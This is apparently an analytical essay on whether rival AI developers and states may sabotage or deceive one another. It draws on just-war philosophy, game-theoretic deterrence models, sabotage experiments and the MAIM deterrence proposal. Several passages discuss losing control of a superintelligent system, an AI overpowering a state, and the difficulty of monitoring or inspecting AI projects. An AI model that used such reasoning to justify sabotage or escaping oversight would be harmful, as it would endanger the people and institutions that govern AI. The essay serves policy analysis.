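The philosopher George Mavrodes gave a different account of wartime duties in *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975). He denied that the immunity of noncombatants is an independent moral rule. He saw it as part of a convention that offers a morally desirable alternative to war, according to Social Science Library's summary. Such a duty is convention-dependent, meaning it exists only because others follow the same rule. For example, driving on the left is wrong in the United States because everyone else there drives on the right, but it is a duty in England.

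Mavrodes thought that without a working convention, unilateral restraint could even be a mistake. *In Response to Mavrodes' "Conventions and the Morality of War"* (Frazier 2006) quotes a passage in which Mavrodes considers a country that could advance a just cause by killing noncombatants without doing disproportionate harm. If that country alone holds back, it seems to choose "the greater of two evils". By the same reasoning, if rivals regularly sabotage one another, a rival with a just cause would have no convention-dependent duty to abstain from sabotage.

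Proportionality still limits what A may do, since Mavrodes kept it as a condition of any just war. Frazier doubts this is enough, because if the damage a country may do depends on how much its enemy threatens to do, two heavily armed enemies could justify destroying each other. Frazier also suggests there may be a duty to create better conventions, even if nobody has a duty to keep one when others don't.

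*War by Agreement* (2019), by Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman, interprets the laws of war as a contract between states. In their view, people have moral rights before any agreement exists but can give up some of them in exchange for others. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists the conditions under which an agreement changes what is right. The parties must actually accept its rules, which involves both following them and regarding them as binding. The rules must leave every party better off than it would be if each relied on self-help, and must not create unfair or disrespectful relationships.

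A ban on sabotage could meet these conditions without a signed treaty if developers already followed it and regarded it as binding. It would not be enough that they had refrained from sabotage, because they might have lacked the opportunity. The requirement that everyone benefit also raises the earlier problem of developers that are behind. If B would do better without the ban and receives no compensation, B has no duty under this account to follow it.

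Unlike Mavrodes, Benbaji and Statman argue that the contract itself covers breaches, so one violation does not void it. On their view, the victim gains a limited right to retaliate, and may respond in kind only if the violation is egregious and widespread, as when an enemy uses weapons of mass destruction.

Burri (2022), in *If You Care About a Rule, Why Weaken Its Enforcement Dimension?*, doubts that a contract can protect deliberate violators in this way. She imagines two neighbours who let each other hold noisy parties until midnight and promise not to call the police if a party runs late. The promise makes sense if neither owns an accurate clock and the police charge a large fee to whoever is wrong about the time, because it protects both from the cost of an honest mistake. But neither has a legitimate interest in protecting someone who knows it is past midnight and carries on.

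Burri concludes that an agreement's limits on how a victim may respond are contractually binding only if the other side broke the rules in good faith. A government might, for example, mistake a rival's defensive preparations for an attack and strike back. An AI developer or state might similarly sabotage a rival because it sincerely and reasonably believes the rival sabotaged it first. Since motives are hard to read, Burri suggests that a victim should perhaps presume good faith until it has clear evidence otherwise. If the breach was deliberate, the victim is bound only by the morality that applied before the agreement, which may still call for restraint.

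Both contractual accounts face the question of who can make such an agreement. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that an authoritarian government can give up its citizens' basic rights on their behalf, because citizens may go along with its rule without endorsing it. Finlay (2022), in *Ethics, Force, and Power*, objects that the theory is modeled on war between decent states, when states should plan for wars against indecent ones, and that it requires states to have roughly equal power. A already regards B's government as a tyranny, and a race for advanced AI may leave one far stronger than the other.

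### Alexander's search for a rule

In *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looked for a rule between unconditional restraint and doing whatever one's rivals do. A dispute among people worried about AI prompted the essay. Some want to help the least irresponsible AI companies win the race, while others want to build a mass political movement to pause or ban AI research. Each group suspects the other of crossing a "deontological bar", a moral line that nobody should cross even for good ends.

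Alexander began with the example of someone who thinks that killing a bad elected leader would save thousands of lives. Such a person is usually wrong, because the killing would bring instability or tyranny. A few people may forecast the consequences correctly, but many more wrongly believe that they can, and anyone who knows this should doubt their own judgement. Even good forecasters should abstain, because the only stable rule is one that applies to everybody, including people who merely think they are good forecasters. The same reasoning applies to an executive at A who feels sure that sabotaging B would save the world, since B's executives may feel equally sure about sabotaging A.

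This suggests asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Alexander objected that this test would require Ukraine to abolish its army. If every country did so, there would be no more wars, but if only Ukraine did, the result would be disastrous. He therefore tried a narrower rule, against being the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine may keep its army because other countries have armies, while assassination remains wrong where it is rare and the authorities punish it. It is hard to decide whether a norm still works, because people who want to break it will treat any violation as proof that it has failed. Alexander did not think recent attempts to assassinate Donald Trump gave Republicans a right to retaliate in kind, and said even a successful one would not.

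The narrower rule also permits too much. Alexander asked whether he could exaggerate the merits of an effective charity on his blog to attract donations. The rule would allow this, because mild misinformation is common online and he would not be the first to break a working norm, but exaggerating still seems wrong.

Alexander's final rule was to avoid acts that would be bad if everyone did them, with one exception. A person may break a norm that has already failed if keeping it would mean cooperating while an enemy takes advantage. Ukraine qualifies for the exception, but Alexander's blog does not, because other bloggers' misinformation is not aimed at him and doesn't doom him to lose.

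Alexander was not fully satisfied with this either. If honesty lost him 10 per cent of his subscribers, he would have to say that the loss was too small to justify lying. But he couldn't say what loss would be large enough, or whether he believed any loss would be. He also considered someone who takes a job as a concentration camp guard, expecting to be slightly less brutal than the other guards. His rule seems to permit this, because the norm against taking such jobs has already failed. A stricter rule that required people to act as though everyone would follow it could forbid the job, but it would bring back the problem of Ukraine's army. He tentatively concluded that neither group in the AI dispute was crossing a moral line.

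For A and B, the exception should apply to deception less often than to sabotage. If B publishes false results, A seldom needs to lie to avoid losing, because it can stop relying on those results and keep its own secret, which is not deception. Repeated sabotage is harder to withstand, because each attack may set A back months while B moves ahead. But damaging B's project would not repair A's, so A would have to show that retaliation would stop further attacks or keep A from losing the race.

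### A developer that suspects sabotage

Suppose one of A's training runs fails and A's investigators find altered data. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that B's leadership ordered the attack, and they know of no other attack. A could respond by sabotaging B's next run. The table gives the verdict each account appears to support, and how it would change if A had proof of repeated, deliberate attacks.

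| Account | 60 per cent confidence in one attack | Proof of repeated, deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel | A may not use dirty methods | A still may not, but it may openly disable the tools B uses to attack |
| Threshold deontology | A may not sabotage B unless this would prevent a great enough harm | The same, though the harm A could prevent may be larger |
| Walzer | One failed run is not a supreme emergency | Repeated failures are not one either, unless they expose A's country to a catastrophe |
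| Mavrodes | A's duty remains if rivals in general still follow the convention | A's duty lapses if the convention has broken down, but its response must be proportionate |
| Benbaji and Statman | The agreement survives, and A may retaliate within limits only if B really broke it | A may retaliate within limits, or in kind if the breaches are egregious and widespread |
| Burri | A should presume that B acted in good faith | The agreed limits on A's response no longer bind it, though ordinary morality still does |
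| Alexander | One doubtful attack does not show that the norm has failed | A may sabotage B if restraint would otherwise make it lose |

When A has only moderate evidence, it should not use sabotage under most of the accounts, though for different reasons. The accounts differ more once A has proof. Nagel holds that an opponent's misconduct does not make dirty methods acceptable. If a taxi driver dumps a passenger's suitcase into the street during an argument over the fare, the passenger still should not flatten the driver's tyres. Mavrodes, Burri and Alexander hold that B's conduct can remove at least one of A's reasons for restraint. All of the accounts allow A to improve its security, publish its evidence or ask its government to take lawful countermeasures.

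Mistakes also have different consequences under the two accounts. If A retaliates whenever it is 60 per cent sure that B has sabotaged it, and its estimates are accurate, four in ten of its retaliations will hit a rival that did nothing. That rival will then have real evidence of sabotage by A. If the two are the only major developers, each may conclude that no convention exists between them, so under Mavrodes's account a single error could end the duty on both sides. Under Nagel's account the duty would survive, because it never depended on what the other side did. The disadvantage for A is that if B really is guilty, B can go on sabotaging it, knowing that A will not answer in kind.

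## The view that no limit survives a decisive prize

Sceptics expect rivals competing for a decisive prize to abandon restraint eventually. They think a promise between rivals lasts only while each side needs something from the other, and such a prize ends that need. The argument is much older than AI. Game theory adds a way to work out how close the end of a contest must be before restraint fails.

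### Hobbes and the realists

Hobbes gave the classic version in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that where no power can punish both sides, whoever keeps an agreement first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to hold back ambition, greed and anger. He thought rulers always lived in this condition, and he compared them to gladiators watching one another with their weapons drawn.

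Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break any agreement when he gains by it, even to seize a kingdom. Hobbes answered that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that allies will not knowingly accept someone who breaks agreements. He added that an attempt to seize a kingdom will probably fail, and that success would teach others to try the same thing. If the prize is decisive, only the point about probable failure still applies, because a developer that wins no longer needs allies and its rivals are too weak to copy its example.

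Realists in international relations apply similar reasoning to modern states. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a state considering a joint gain has to ask which side will gain more, because its partner may later use the difference against it. John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that great powers can never be sure of one another's intentions, so their safest course is to become much stronger than everyone else. A state that reasons this way would give up sabotage only as long as the ban didn't weaken its position in the AI race.

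### Private information and commitment problems

Realists still have to explain why rivals fight when fighting harms both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that because war damages both sides, there is nearly always some settlement they would both prefer. He argued that rational leaders might fail to reach it mainly because of private information and commitment problems.

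Each side knows its own strength better than its rival does, and has a motive to mislead. B might exaggerate its progress to get better terms, or understate it so that A doesn't attack. A knows this, so it may disbelieve B even when B is telling the truth. A ban on deception would help if both sides kept it, but B would be most tempted to lie when the truth was most dangerous to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* adds that greater intelligence would not necessarily solve the problem. Two very capable AI systems could reasonably start with different beliefs about whether a threat is a bluff.

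A commitment problem can arise even when both sides have complete information. Suppose control over advanced AI is worth 100, and A and B could fight over it today with equal chances of winning, each losing 10 in the fight. Fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both would prefer any settlement that gave each of them more than 40. But suppose B's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. B could then get 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting and would accept no less, which leaves A with at most 20. B can promise today to leave A with 45, but nothing will force B to keep that promise next year. A therefore does better to attack now, although both would prefer the promised split if B could bind itself to it.

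A ban on sabotage has the same weakness, because B may have no reason to comply once it is ahead.

### When restraint pays

If A and B face each other repeatedly, the threat of future retaliation can partly replace a court in enforcing a limit. Suppose that in each round either side can sabotage the other. Let R be what each gets when both hold back, P what each gets when both commit sabotage, and T what one side gets by sabotaging a rival that holds back. The weight d is how much the next round counts compared with this one, so if d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. The victim detects sabotage with probability q, which depends on inspections and monitoring. Once a victim detects sabotage, both sides commit sabotage in every later round.

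By sabotaging B once, A gains T − R in the present round. With probability q, it then gets P instead of R in every round that follows. The loss in the next round is worth d(R − P) today, the loss in the round after that is worth d²(R − P), and so on. The whole series adds up to d(R − P)/(1 − d). A therefore does at least as well by holding back if:

T − R ≤ d q (R − P) / (1 − d)

If A gets T = 5 for sabotaging B while B holds back, R = 3 when both hold back and P = 1 when both sabotage, then sabotage gains A 2 now, but A loses 2 in every later round if B finds out. If B is certain to find out, restraint holds as long as the discount factor d is at least 0.5. If B detects only one act in five, d has to be at least 0.83.

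The chance that the contest will end lowers d, because a round that may never come is worth less. Suppose A would give the next round a weight of 0.95 if it were sure to happen, and each round carries a chance h that the contest ends. Then d = 0.95(1 − h). With one-in-five detection, restraint holds when h is 0.10 (d = 0.855) but fails when h is 0.15 (d ≈ 0.81). The threshold is about 12 per cent, so restraint can break down even when the contest is unlikely to end in any particular round.

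Waltz's point about relative gains makes this worse. If A cares only about its lead over B, it values mutual restraint and mutual sabotage equally, because both leave the rivals level. R − P is then zero, so no threat of retaliation can deter A.

### What the calculation leaves out

The condition assumes that A and B are equals with the same payoffs in every round, that retaliation lasts forever, and that neither side retaliates by mistake. It also assigns both sides the same value when the contest ends, although a decisive prize is worth far more to the winner. The table starts from the case with a one-in-five chance of detection and changes one assumption at a time.

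| Assumption | Lowest d at which restraint holds | Highest chance per round that the contest ends |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-five detection | 0.83 | 12% |
| Certain detection | 0.50 | 47% |
| Sabotaging a restrained rival pays 9 instead of 5 | 0.94 | 1% |
| The winner gets 100, and sabotage raises the saboteur's chance of winning from 50% to 60% if the contest ends in that round | 0.87 | 8% |
| A technical fault starts retaliation in 5% of rounds without sabotage | 0.91 | 4% |
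| Mutual sabotage pays 0 instead of 1 | 0.77 | 19% |

A larger immediate gain from sabotage weakens the agreement most, and better detection strengthens it most. The prize lowers the limit to 8 per cent if sabotage helps only in the round when it happens. If sabotage set B back for several rounds, the limit would be even lower.

If retaliation is permanent, one false alarm can lead to endless sabotage. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts note in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that an honest mistake can set off long-term retaliation between developers, and they suggest studying apology and forgiveness as remedies. But forgiveness also weakens deterrence. With a one-in-five chance of detection, each round of retaliation lowers a saboteur's expected payoff by at most 0.4, while sabotage brings an immediate gain of 2. Retaliation would have to last more than five rounds to deter anyone.

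### Larger prizes and cheaper sabotage

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), the economist Edward Lazear modelled workers who compete for a prize of higher pay. They can improve their chances by working harder or by sabotaging their colleagues' output. Both become more attractive as the gap between the winner's pay and the losers' pay widens.

Saboteurs hide what they do, so economists have tested this prediction in laboratories. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) divided 336 students into groups of one employer and three workers. The employer set the workers' total pay and how much more the winner would get than the losers, from 0 to 192 points. Each worker then chose and paid for an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50. Effort raised the worker's own output, sabotage lowered the output of both other workers, and luck could raise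 or lower each worker's output by up to 60 points. The worker with the highest output won. The groups stayed the same for all 30 rounds.

In this set-up, one more unit of sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120, so it adds 1/120 of the pay gap to the worker's expected pay. That unit costs a tenth of the level of sabotage already chosen. A worker who cares only about money should therefore choose a level equal to a twelfth of the pay gap, which is 16 for a gap of 192.

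Sabotage rose with the pay gap, but only about half as steeply as the model predicted. In the basic version, it averaged 5.7 when everyone received the same pay and 11.0 when there was a winner's prize. The 5.7 is notable because the model predicts no sabotage under equal pay, when workers have nothing to gain from it.

Other versions of the experiment tested ways to reduce sabotage. When the instructions called the destructive choice "sabotage" instead of giving it a neutral label, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. When the four players could message one another, it fell to 4.4, partly because many employers then chose equal pay. But messages no longer reduced sabotage in the final round, as the sceptics would expect.

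The largest pay gap in the experiment was slightly less than one euro per round, so the experiment can show the direction of the effect but not what people would do for a decisive prize. It also had a third party who could shrink the prize, whereas A and B have no employer to do this.

Expecting sabotage can do harm too. Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm ran an experiment in which people did real work and could influence how their competitors' performance was measured. Harbring and Irlenbusch report that participants who expected such interference put in less effort. If developers react the same way, mutual sabotage will hurt them beyond the direct damage. This would lower P, which makes restraint easier to sustain, as the last row of the table shows.

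Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied sabotage outside the laboratory, using 1,422 judo fights at the world championships of 2007 and 2009. Judo referees penalise fighters who block an opponent's attack by forbidden means, such as bending back a finger. A first minor penalty gave the opponent a score before 2009, but was only a warning from then on. The share of fighters who received no such penalty fell from 66.3 to 42.3 per cent, and the average number per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Weaker fighters were more likely to break the rules, and they were more likely to target stronger opponents.

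This study tested the effect of weaker penalties for sabotage rather than a larger prize, so it bears more on penalties and detection than on Lazear's prediction. It also counts some conduct that only delays a fight, such as being too defensive, as sabotage. Football gives a closer test of the prediction. Balafoutas and colleagues cite two studies which found that teams played more defensively and committed more fouls when organisers awarded more points for a win. Together, the experiments and the sports data make it likely that larger prizes and weaker penalties both increase sabotage. The finding about weaker fighters also fits the worry that developers who are behind have most to gain from sabotage.

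### What players did in AI race exercises

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about a race to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. Four teams usually play, two as states and two as technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they may keep either choice secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

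In most games, teams secretly used underhand tactics that they condemned in public. One company, for example, signed a treaty against research without adequate safety work and continued that research in private. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed its final system because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator nearly always offered that choice.

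The exercise was not designed to test limits on methods, though its results seem to count against them. The same people designed and ran the game, decided the outcomes of many of the players' moves, and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe patterns with words such as "often" rather than counts. Asking teams in secret whether they want to defect may give them the idea. Most importantly, the game ends, so a team that breaks a treaty in the last turn faces no later consequences. The exercise therefore builds in the final round that sceptics think will destroy restraint. It shows how people behave when they believe they are in a final round, but not whether real developers will face one.

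### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer Hobbes's Foole in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He distinguished two ways of being rational. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits it most each time, so it breaks a promise whenever it would gain by doing so. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people it expects to keep theirs, provided it does better than if nobody cooperated. It keeps its word even in the last round, because its restraint doesn't depend on future punishment.

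Gauthier argued that an agent does better as a constrained maximiser if others can tell what kind of agent it is. Nobody would knowingly make an agreement with a straightforward maximiser, which would therefore lose the benefits of cooperation. He accepted that people can judge one another's dispositions only imperfectly, so his argument depends on how often they judge correctly.

Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B is a constrained maximiser. With the payoffs used earlier, and 0 for a developer that holds back while its rival commits sabotage, A does better as a constrained maximiser only if constrained maximisers recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as cheats fool them. If they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, cheats must fool them less than 32 per cent of the time. But if the payoff from sabotaging a restrained rival is 21 instead of 5, the ratio must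 be above 10.5, and cheats must fool them less than 8 per cent of the time. A larger prize therefore makes the condition for Gauthier's argument harder to meet.

The dispositions of companies and governments are also harder to discern than those of individuals, and they can change with their leaders. More fundamentally, some critics object that A may benefit from becoming the sort of developer that keeps its promises, yet still have better reason to break them when the decisive moment arrives. Gauthier thought that if a disposition is rational to adopt, acting on it is rational too, but many philosophers reject this inference.

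### A prize that might destroy the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the sceptics' assumptions that states put survival first and that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They conclude that such states should avoid racing to build it.

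A state that sees the dangers of a race to build superintelligence would rather nobody raced. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have grounds to attack the project before it was finished. The project's makers might also lose control of a system strong enough to overwhelm whole armies. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would gain the same advantage over their own country.

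This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the other state will hold back exceeds one in nine. Checks on compliance could therefore be far from perfect and still be enough.

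The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other. Above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that trusts its own engineers and fears its rival's might well put the figure that high. The paper itself gives a case in which a survival-minded state would race. In that case, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back.

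The argument also supports an agreement to stop the race, whereas A and B are considering an agreement not to interfere with each other's projects while the race continues. If it continues, the paper's reasoning suggests that each side will see the other's project as a threat to its existence and may attack it. MAIM would turn that threat of attack into a policy. On the paper's assumptions, a ban on sabotage would be much more secure as part of a wider agreement on what to build than on its own.

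### Sharing discoveries with a developer that is behind

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances and other factors contributed to this restraint, along with the treaty.

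The leader can get the laggard to stop racing by sharing discoveries, but not by paying it money. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to rejoin the race, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. In the model, such bargains are possible even when neither side can observe the other perfectly.

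Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for finishing first are high, agreements work only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind cannot credibly threaten the leader, while one that is very close may prefer to try to win.

A could offer B the same kind of payment for giving up sabotage, which would ease the earlier problem of compensating a developer that is behind. But the model's results would apply directly only if B also gave up at least part of the race. And because the bargain works by keeping a decisive lead from forming, it protects B only while B can still catch up.

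### Whether the prize is decisive

The sceptics' argument is strongest if the first developer to finish no longer needs anyone else. Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions that would have to hold for this to happen between nuclear powers. The new system would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because others could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. It would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation by finding and disabling nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines. The winner would have to be sure this had succeeded before acting on its lead.

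Nobody has shown that AI will meet either condition, and there are reasons to doubt the first. Discoveries spread between countries through publication, recruitment and theft. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often completed the most advanced system in the same final turn, although this is partly a result of the game's rules. But automated research might speed up progress so much that rivals could not close a lead of even a few months. A decisive prize is possible, but a large and temporary lead seems more likely on present evidence.

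The prize is even less likely to be decisive between firms in one country. A company that finishes first still needs chips, electricity, customers and its government's permission, and courts can punish it for sabotage. It would escape these constraints only if its AI system could overpower the state.

Rivals can abandon a limit because they believe the contest may soon end, even if they are wrong. In the example with one-in-five detection, A abandons restraint if it thinks the contest has a 15 per cent chance of ending each round. B may do the same because it thinks A believes this. Leaders who describe AI as a race with a single winner therefore make limits harder to keep. Rivals have more reason to keep them if they expect to deal with each other afterwards.

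A and B also don't know when the end will come. If they knew which round was last, their agreement would fail from the start, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so this uncertainty can keep a limit in place for years. But it also means that either side may abandon the limit without warning when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the end is near.

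## The view that sabotage should stay available as a deterrent

If rivals will break any promise once a decisive advantage is within reach, threatening to sabotage whoever tries to gain it may work better. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed such a threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Governments, in this case those of A and B, would make the threat, rather than the companies.

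### Why a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage

The argument begins with what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a year would bring a decade of advances. A state that started three months before its rivals would be thirty months ahead, at the old rate of progress, when they began. It might use that lead to escape nuclear retaliation.

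Rivals would be in danger whether the state kept control of its system or lost it. Better safety research would not stop the state from using the system to dominate them, and a promise of peaceful use would not protect them if the state lost control.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think rivals could stop such a project. Training the most capable systems takes huge data centres, which no state can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long. A state planning a recursion must therefore expect others to disable the project, which may be enough to deter it from trying.

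The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM more realistic than a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

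### Keeping the threat limited

Much of the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues is about limiting how states sabotage one another. States would agree on a ladder of responses that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks and wider hostilities. Each would tell the others what might move it up the ladder, so that nobody mistook a limited act for the start of a war. States would also build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

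Other measures would keep projects open to inspection and attack. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. States could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. Inspectors, or eventually AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying, could help states avoid attacking data centres that just run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and expect it to give states a reason to accept inspections.

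MAIM is therefore compatible with a ban on deception and would probably need one, since a state that disguised its data centres would defeat the inspections. Covert sabotage is less compatible with MAIM. If the target mistakes a sabotaged training run for an accident, it loses time but doesn't learn that it has crossed a line, so the attack doesn't deter its next attempt.

### Seeing a bid in time

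Sabotage can only stop a project that rivals notice. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons they might not. Chips and data centres are easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US policymakers with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Research is spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency could assess it. Spies sent to monitor a rival might also steal its methods and speed up their own side's work.

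A state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and the state correctly flags 90 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the others. On average, it will raise 14 alarms, 9.5 of them false, so if it attacks after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks will hit harmless projects. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent, that share falls to about one in six.

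If A's state believes, even mistakenly, that B's state is about to attack, it may strike first, and B's state can reason the same way. The threat of sabotage also gives developers more reason to understate their progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that states would spy on one another and fear sudden breakthroughs even without MAIM, which at least proposes inspections. This is a fair answer to the claim that the danger would vanish without MAIM, but a weaker argument against banning sabotage. A state that misreads its rival has grounds to attack under MAIM, while under a ban it would still have promised not to attack.

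### Where the line lies

In the nuclear standoff, both sides knew which event would bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no such event, because a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold, and that most projections put superintelligence months or years after it. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that the gap could be days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in that case, inspections could support an earlier threshold.

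Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a line has to be exact. US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But an attack that blacks out a country is obvious, while the automation of research can happen gradually and go unnoticed. If AI systems do 80 per cent of B's research under human supervision, A's state may think this is effectively a recursion, while B may regard the systems as ordinary office software. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, so those companies' plans would cross the line they propose.

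### Strikes that fail or escalate

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter a state. Giving in means losing its AI programme, which is much the same loss it would suffer if it carried on and was sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

The threat of sabotage is a much stronger deterrent if sabotage would leave B's state worse off than the standoff. Suppose, for illustration, that dominance is worth 100 to B's state and the standoff is worth 40. If sabotage would merely return it to the standoff, a bid for dominance is worthwhile whenever the bid has any chance of success. If sabotage would leave it with 30, because it had also lost equipment and goodwill, a bid is worthwhile unless the sabotage is at least 86 per cent likely to succeed. If sabotage would leave it with nothing,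 a 60 per cent chance that the sabotage succeeds is enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its bid. The state has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, it may choose less dangerous methods, and its persistence shows others what it intends. These costs make a bid less attractive, but effective protection makes one more attractive by reducing the chance that sabotage succeeds.

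Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage is likely to succeed. The owner can rebuild a damaged data centre or move the training elsewhere, and future systems may need less concentrated hardware. They also think the targeted state could deter sabotage. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If US leaders expected this, they would ignore China's threat of sabotage.

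Hendrycks and Khoja use the American warning to show that a vague threat can deter, while Wildeford and Delaney use the same warning to show that sabotage may be too dangerous to threaten. If the warning is as effective as Hendrycks and Khoja think, it should also discourage serious attacks on American data centres, which counts against MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rational states will clash over superintelligence unless they cooperate, and that an agreed escalation ladder makes the clashes smaller. They add that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project is enough to deter states. That prospect may deter a state from starting a project, but after an attack the victim will still look for someone to blame, and may choose the wrong state.

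### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the coercive state is the one seeking total power over the others, and that a rival threatening its project is only trying to preserve a balance.

The answer works if the target really is seeking total power. But A's state might begin a recursion only because it fears that B's state is about to. B's state would see this as a bid for dominance, and each could then claim to be defending itself. The claim of a supreme emergency has the same problem when both sides make it. MAIM is also meant to be partly coercive, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to give states leverage to demand inspections.

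Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people now regard training an AI system as normal business and an attack on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Even if opinion changes, a state that accepted MAIM would be agreeing to preserve roughly the present balance of power, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States would want to give up the chance of a more democratic world order.

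Some RAND researchers propose other routes to stability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, and aims to deter conflict without disrupting American progress in AI. If a state can withstand a rival's breakthrough, the breakthrough is less decisive and the state has less need to prevent it, which should make a ban on sabotage easier to keep. Under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects vulnerable, so the two approaches may conflict over how well to protect data centres.

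### Stopping projects outside an agreement

People who want a treaty instead of a standoff may still need a way to use force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model required.

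Such a treaty fails if anyone outside it keeps developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

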